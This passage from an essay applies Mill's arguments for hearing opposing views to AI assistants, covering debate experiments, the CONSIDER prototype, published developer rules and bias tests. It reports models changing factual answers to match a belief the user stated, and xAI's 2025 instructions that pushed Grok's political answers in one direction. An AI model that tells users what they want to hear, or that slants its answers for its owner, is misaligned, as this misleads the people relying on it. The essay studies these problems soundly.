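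The table shows how often people were right. The last two rows split the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser's side was correct.

| What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

After a debate, people's confidence also matched their accuracy better. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

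The researchers had assigned each copy its side, so neither debater was sincere. Insincere opposition can therefore help people judge a factual claim, whether or not it helps them think creatively. Nemeth's participants had to come up with their own ideas, whereas the people judging these debates only had to choose between two answers, and each debater's job was to expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

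However, the comparison is unfair to a good assistant. The single adviser was wrong about half the time because the researchers chose its side at random, and assistants do much better than that on questions with known answers. Suppose an adviser is right a fraction p of the time and people respond to it as they did in the experiment. The percentage of right answers would then be

83.9p + 37.4(1 − p)

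When p is about 0.70, this equals the 70.1% accuracy that people achieved after a debate. Above that threshold, a single adviser leads to more right answers than a debate. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, people would answer correctly about 82% of the time. The threshold would be almost the same if they believed everything the adviser said, because their accuracy would then equal the adviser's.

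So if accuracy is all that matters, a correct verdict on the MMR vaccine is better for a parent than a debate about it. The case for debate is stronger on the minimum wage, where nobody can show that an assistant's verdicts are right at least 70% of the time. But the 70.1% figure comes from claims that researchers could check, so nobody knows how well people judge debates about questions like the minimum wage.

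### Asking for one side

Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had to listen to both debaters, but people using an assistant can ask it to support what they already think. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond to such requests. They stated a belief on one of ten topics, ranging from abortion to gravity, and told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that supported it or on those that challenged it. They then asked whether the belief was true and required a yes or no with a brief explanation.

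Each belief appeared with both instructions, so a model that ignored them would give the answer the user seemed to want half the time. The models gave that answer between 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time. When the question was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the figure was 75%, which is what a model would score if it obeyed the instruction half the time and ignored it the other half. Stating a belief without asking for support or challenge had much less effect.

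Some of the answers that looked wrong had a reason behind them. Some models mentioned geometries such as that of a sphere, where the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A devil's advocate must be able to argue either side, so it is not a fault in itself for a model to give one-sided reasons. The problem is that the models often changed their answers too, when the users had asked only for reasons. If someone who thinks the MMR vaccine causes autism asks for supporting evidence, an assistant can describe what there is, such as signs of autism often appearing around the age when children get the vaccine, and still say that the vaccine does not cause autism.

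Asking for opposition is also risky when the user's belief is true. Someone who rightly believes that the vaccine does not cause autism, and asks for the best case that it does, will hear a single adviser argue for the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it gave it up about half the time. A user who asked for the opposing case would know why the assistant was making it, which may make the argument easier to resist, but having a second advocate reply would be safer.

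### Structured disagreement: the CONSIDER prototype

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* describes CONSIDER, a prototype that a team at Oxford based on Mill's three arguments. The team built it for disputes, such as those over abortion, immigration and war, in which people's opinions are part of their identity and a principled compromise is unlikely. Mill's arguments suit such disputes because each gives people a reason to listen to an opponent even if they never agree.

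Some earlier tools treated a conversation as successful if it moved people towards the middle of a scale. The Oxford team points out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI. They want users to understand their own values better and see how these differ from a coherent alternative. A session has five stages:

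1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary, which the user can correct.
3. A second agent reads the summary and writes a profile of an opponent. This sets out the opponent's values, the commitments it will not give up, the claims it would make, and its main reason for rejecting the user's view.
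4. A third agent argues with the user from this profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out where exactly the two sides differ, for instance whether they disagree about facts or about values.
5. Other models analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed or disagreed, how seriously the user took counterarguments, and which moral considerations came up.

The third stage partly meets Mill's demand for a believer. A sycophantic model might adopt the user's assumptions as an argument goes on, but CONSIDER fixes the opponent's commitments before the argument begins. The user therefore faces a position that stays stable, as a sincere person's might, even though nobody holds it. The design also departs from Mill in its aim, since his champion was eager to convert the learner, whereas CONSIDER instructs its agent to put clarifying values ahead of winning.

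The researchers have no evidence yet that CONSIDER benefits its users. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed what could go wrong. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine, which has no social consequences for them, to arguing with people. They might treat the exchange as a contest, or become more entrenched if they feel the AI is attacking their identity. They might also start describing their values in the AI's words instead of their own. The researchers call for controlled experiments and longer studies of whether users become more willing to discuss such subjects with other people.

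The prototype cannot look up evidence. If its list included assisted dying, it could help a user think about how to weigh a patient's choice against the danger of pressure, but it could not check a claim about how safeguards have worked elsewhere. It would be a poor opponent in a debate on the minimum wage for the same reason.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that AI should ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the judgement to the user. He starts from the claim that modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle. Those who refuse help from AI may therefore lose agency, becoming less able to achieve their aims, but those who accept it may lose autonomy and end up living by priorities that someone else has chosen.

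Koralus compares AI advice with "nudges", which influence people's choices without removing any options. An employer that enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out forces no one to join, but some people stay only because they never considered the question. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that choices are always arranged in some way. Koralus replies that this does not make deliberate steering inevitable. Many old cities took shape gradually without a plan, and calling the result urban planning adds nothing.

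He worries that AI could steer vast numbers of people in this way and weaken the process by which they each learn by adapting to the circumstances they find. He calls such steering "digital rhetoric". He proposes instead AI that asks "catalytic questions" and supports open-ended inquiry while keeping the complexity manageable.

A bare verdict on the minimum wage resembles the pension default in that users can reject it, but doing so takes effort, and they may not notice that they had a choice. If the assistant first asked how large a rise they had in mind, and whether they were worried about jobs or hours, users would discover that the answer depends on details like these.

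Questions can also steer people. Mill wrote that Socrates directed his "with consummate skill" towards showing people that they did not understand the subject. An assistant that asked only about struggling small businesses would push users towards one side of the minimum-wage debate without stating an opinion, and users might find this harder to detect than a verdict. Questions also take time. A parent whose child has a vaccination appointment in an hour needs to know that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Asking her what she means by "cause" would leave her less able to act, so Koralus's own concern for agency is a reason to answer her directly.

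### When one model writes both sides

In the COVID-19 experiment, the same model argued both sides. CONSIDER likewise uses versions of a single model, Llama 3, to summarise the user's opinion and write the opponent's. If a model has never learned a good argument, neither side will use it, though the exchange may still look complete. A developer that wanted to protect one position could also make the model argue the other side weakly, and users would have trouble noticing.

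Mill found a similar fault, which he called "incurable", in the medieval disputations. The pupils argued both sides, but they took their premises from authority, so neither side questioned those premises. Users of AI can at least get the opposing case from another company's model. That model may supply arguments that the first one left out, although the two may share errors.

This remedy, like most of the others, depends on the user making an effort. People who feel sure they are right have no reason to ask for the other side, and Mill worried about them most. Developers could have assistants offer opposition unprompted, as Córdova and colleagues did when their AI stepped in after quick agreement. The Oxford team suggests that general assistants could switch to structured disagreement when a user raises a contested moral question. But users may dislike an assistant that argues when they only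 want an answer, and the seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment show how easily people can ignore opposition they didn't ask for.

### The argued verdict on the minimum wage

A simpler way for an AI to provide opposition without being asked is to argue for its verdict and answer an objection to it. If it concludes that the minimum wage eliminates few jobs, it can raise the objection that short-term comparisons of neighbouring areas miss slow job losses, and reply that longer comparisons should detect many of those losses. The reader then has a reason to doubt the verdict and can judge whether the reply answers it.

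But this is the arrangement Mill considered inadequate, because the teacher chooses the objection, words it, and attaches a refutation. An economist who believed the objection would not leave the matter there. She might say:

> You admit that short comparisons miss slow changes, and then rely on long ones. But the longer a comparison runs, the more the two areas will differ for other reasons. If a new factory opens in the area that raised its minimum wage, the jobs it brings will hide the jobs that the rise destroyed.

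A defender of the verdict could answer that researchers compare many pairs of areas, so chance events such as a new factory opening tend to cancel out. The economist could reply that they won't cancel out if places tend to raise their minimum wage when they are already growing. An argued verdict ends before this exchange, so a reader may think the first reply settled the question.

An assistant could continue the exchange and let the opponent answer each reply. It could also quote an economist who really holds the opposing view and link to her work, which would be closer to what Mill asked for than having the assistant imitate one. But the user would still lack an opponent they could persuade. If they found a flaw in the economist's argument, she would not hear about it, and the assistant might agree with them whether or not they were right.

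## Do the rules written for AI assistants answer Mill's arguments?

The assistant's developer mostly determines whether a user gets an argued verdict, a survey answer or a single word. Some developers now publish the rules they want their models to follow, so anyone can compare those rules with Mill's arguments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a long document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Elon Musk's company xAI has published system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, for its assistant Grok.

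### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI released the latest version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It groups the rules under five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) says objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

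In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out what objectivity means for different kinds of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so the assistant should clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong.

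Under these rules, an assistant should give a verdict to a parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but survey the different views for a voter who asks about assisted dying. A parent might also ask why the vaccine causes autism, which falsely assumes that it does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

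The minimum wage is harder to place, because OpenAI's list had no category for factual questions on which experts disagree. Under a more general rule for topics with several perspectives, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each one and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI's closest example was a question about raising taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer has revenue and fairness on one side and lost investment and capital flight on the other, and ends with the point that the decision involves balancing revenue, efficiency and fairness.

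That answer treats a factual dispute and a moral one in the same way. The factual dispute is about how much investment higher taxes discourage, and the evidence may favour one side. Whether the wealthy ought to pay more is partly a question of values. If an assistant answered the minimum-wage question in this style, users could not tell which parts of the disagreement a better study might settle.

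Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the broad aim that Claude be very helpful while also being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". AINews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness* lists more specific rules for politics, including using neutral terminology, engaging respectfully and not trying to persuade. Anthropic also trains Claude to discuss complex issues without partisan framing and to acknowledge both traditional values and progressive perspectives. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* adds that Claude should not make political claims without proof.

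xAI took a different approach in July 2025, when it rewrote Grok's instructions after the assistant had behaved so badly that the company publicly apologised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* quotes the new prompt. On controversial questions, Grok should search for sources that represent all parties and assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. It should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if empirical evidence supports them well. And if a user asks a subjective political question but demands a partisan answer or a particular format, Grok may ignore the demand.

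So Grok might have given a longer answer to someone who insisted on a one-word answer about assisted dying. OpenAI handled such demands more playfully. In one of its approved replies, the user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the assistant tosses an imaginary coin and answers yes, making it plain that the verdict has no grounds.

### What the US government requires of the models it buys

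On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies must apply them. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing.

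The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The neutrality principle bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

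Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask for bias test results, system prompts and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. National security systems are exempt. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, Vought's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

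These are conditions of sale, so they don't silence anyone in Mill's sense. A company can turn down the contract, or sell the government one model and the public another. But Mill also worried about economic pressure, and the federal government is a very large customer. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Anthropic publicised its scores in November 2025, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI. The Decoder interprets Claude's training to acknowledge traditional values as a concession to political demands. The timing fits that interpretation but doesn't prove the motive, and Mill's partial-truth argument would give Anthropic a reason to do the same under any government.

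A more serious problem is that the agency buying a model also decides whether it complies. Vought does not set a passing score or provide for an outside judge. If the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought an assistant that contradicted the agency's website on vaccines and autism, the agency's own officials would judge whether the answer was truthful.

### How the rules compare with Mill's three arguments

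OpenAI's rules do well on Mill's most basic requirement, that people can hear the other side, and an assistant that follows them does not assume infallibility. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told assistants not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since refusing to discuss it "is itself a form of agenda". One of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer describes Tiananmen Square as a historic site and leaves out the 1989 massacre, much like the answers of models built to withhold political content. Users can also ask for the case for almost any position.

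A survey answer also avoids spreading a wrong verdict, but it gives the user no verdict to test. "Economists disagree about the minimum wage" will probably remain true whatever the next study finds, whereas "moderate increases eliminate few jobs" could turn out to be false. A restaurant owner who has watched nearby restaurants close can challenge the second claim and perhaps learn why her town is unusual, but she has no reason to challenge the first. The survey answer may still misreport what economists have found, and an outsider would have difficulty noticing.

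The rule about giving the strongest arguments for each position is close to what Mill wanted in his partial-truth argument. But when the assistant divides its attention by both acceptance and evidence, the two can conflict. Suppose an answer has 200 words for two views with equally good evidence, and 90% of people accept one of them. The minority view gets 100 words if the assistant goes by evidence, but only 20 if it goes by acceptance. OpenAI's rule did not specify how to combine acceptance and evidence. Mill would have given the minority view extra attention, but an assistant in 1760 that went by acceptance would have given Rousseau, then in the minority, a sentence or two.

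An example of a difficult case would help here. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 version is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do when the choice is hard.

OpenAI's stated aims address Mill's dead-dogma argument better than the answers it has approved. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". But the approved answer on taxing the wealthy leaves out replies to objections, and Mill considered those replies part of understanding an opinion. A reader learns that high taxes may drive rich people abroad, but not how a supporter of the taxes would respond.

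On settled questions, the rules allow an answer without reasons. OpenAI wanted straightforward answers without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", so a plain "no" to the parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism would comply. Neither the rule for facts nor the rule for moral questions requires the assistant to reach a conclusion and argue for it.

Both companies also discourage persuasion, which Mill welcomed. But OpenAI allowed an assistant to persuade on request. For example, if a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change their mind, it should try.

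| Rule | Can users test and correct the answer? | Must it include what the other side has noticed? | Does it give users reasons to work with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on settled facts | Yes, because it makes a definite claim | Not usually, and little may be missing | Evidence, but a plain answer can comply |
| OpenAI on moral questions | Only its description of the dispute | Yes, in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Arguments for each side, but no replies required |
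| Anthropic on politics | Yes, where it makes a claim, since claims need proof | Yes, including traditional and progressive views | Arguments in neutral terms, with no attempt to persuade |
| xAI, July 2025 | Yes, because it may state unpopular conclusions | Yes, from sources representing all parties | Evidence for unpopular claims |
| US federal principles | Users can report violations to the vendor | No, though it must acknowledge uncertainty | Agencies can ask about features that cite sources |

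Publishing the rules also makes them easier to correct, because a critic who finds a bad rule can persuade the developer to change it for everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one purpose of the Model Spec and reports that public feedback has led to many changes. It also repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one of the 2025 examples, a company instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction.

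### How developers measure compliance

Anthropic tests political even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite sides. For example, one request might ask for an argument in favour of raising the minimum wage and the other for an argument against it. Another AI model then grades whether the two replies treat the sides equally. The Decoder reports that in the November 2025 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%.

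The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. To check it, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, a model from Meta. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. An example would be answering a request for the case against a minimum-wage rise by saying only that the subject is complicated. A grader that counts such evasive replies as fair would give good scores to answers that don't help the user.

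Equal treatment is also the wrong standard for settled questions. If a model wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, it would be even-handed, but one of the essays would be misleading. Even on political questions, a model could write excellent essays for both sides and still choose the same side whenever a user asks which is right. The score would not reveal this. *MillStone* is more useful here because it records which side a model takes.

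OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news report, the test checks whether a model talks as if it had political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. The report objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". One-sided coverage matters most to Mill's partial-truth argument, because a model that never claims an opinion or amplifies emotional language could still omit the best argument against what it has just told the user.

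In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader set of tests called Model Spec Evals, which use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of its rules as possible. OpenAI reports that its models follow the rules better over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. It also treats the rules partly as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. 林 reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version of the rules, it again acknowledged that its models did not yet fully comply.

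The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in 2025 the newspaper put the same 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of xAI's instructions. By 6 July, after Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", xAI had told it to be politically incorrect. Grok then answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

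Repeating the same questions makes the effect of the changes easier to see, but the test measures political direction, not accuracy, so an answer that moves to the right may become more or less accurate. xAI's instructions moved many of its assistant's answers in a single political direction. This makes it harder to argue that xAI's rule follows Mill, even though telling an assistant not to avoid unpopular claims sounds like a way to invite neglected opinions.

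All of these tests grade what a model writes, not what readers take from it. A model could get a perfect score while its users remember only the conclusion, or come away from a survey answer thinking that nobody knows anything about the minimum wage. Developers could measure what readers retain fairly cheaply by showing the graded answers to volunteers and asking them, a week later, to give the best argument on each side. The even-handedness scores also don't show whether a model would change a mistaken answer when given a good reason, which Mill's fallibility argument makes at least as important as balance.

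### Should an assistant state its conclusion?

People who want assistants to state well-supported conclusions can point out that a survey answer usually contains a judgement anyway, because an assistant has to decide how strong the evidence on each side is in order to divide the space accordingly. If it gives seven sentences to studies that found no job losses and two to studies that found some, it has implied that the evidence for no losses is stronger. Stating the conclusion lets users see that judgement and argue with it. When an assistant withholds a well-supported conclusion, it also leaves users to weigh the studies themselves, which few have time to do.

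OpenAI's main reason for reticence was that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". It wanted assistants to help people explore a question without influencing their conclusions, and accepted that this would sometimes mean staying neutral about things some people find morally wrong. The experiment in which people followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma, often without noticing, shows that the worry is reasonable. Bad moral advice from an assistant can also mislead far more people than bad advice from a friend, because the assistant can give it to millions.

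The exception for slavery shows how hard it is to choose between these positions. When Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859, slavery was legal in the southern United States and many educated people there defended it. An assistant that treated it as a contested moral question would have described both positions and taken no stance, which now looks like a shameful failure. But an assistant that gave verdicts would have learned its opinions from the writing of the time. If most of that writing had been books and newspapers published in Charleston, the assistant might have told its users that slavery was right, whereas a survey answer would at least have shown them the abolitionists' case.

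Whether reticence would have been better in 1859 depends on how good the assistant's moral judgement would have been. Nobody knows how good today's assistants' judgement is on the questions that still divide people. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to withhold a verdict on assisted dying than on the minimum wage, where later evidence can show that the assistant was wrong.

Grok's changes in July 2025 provide another argument for reticence. If millions of people rely on an assistant for political conclusions, whoever writes its instructions can alter those conclusions in a few days. Yet the owner of a reticent assistant has a similar power, because it can choose which arguments the assistant includes and how well the assistant presents them. This influence would be harder to detect. The Times could track Grok's move to the right because its reporters could classify Grok's answers as left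 or right.
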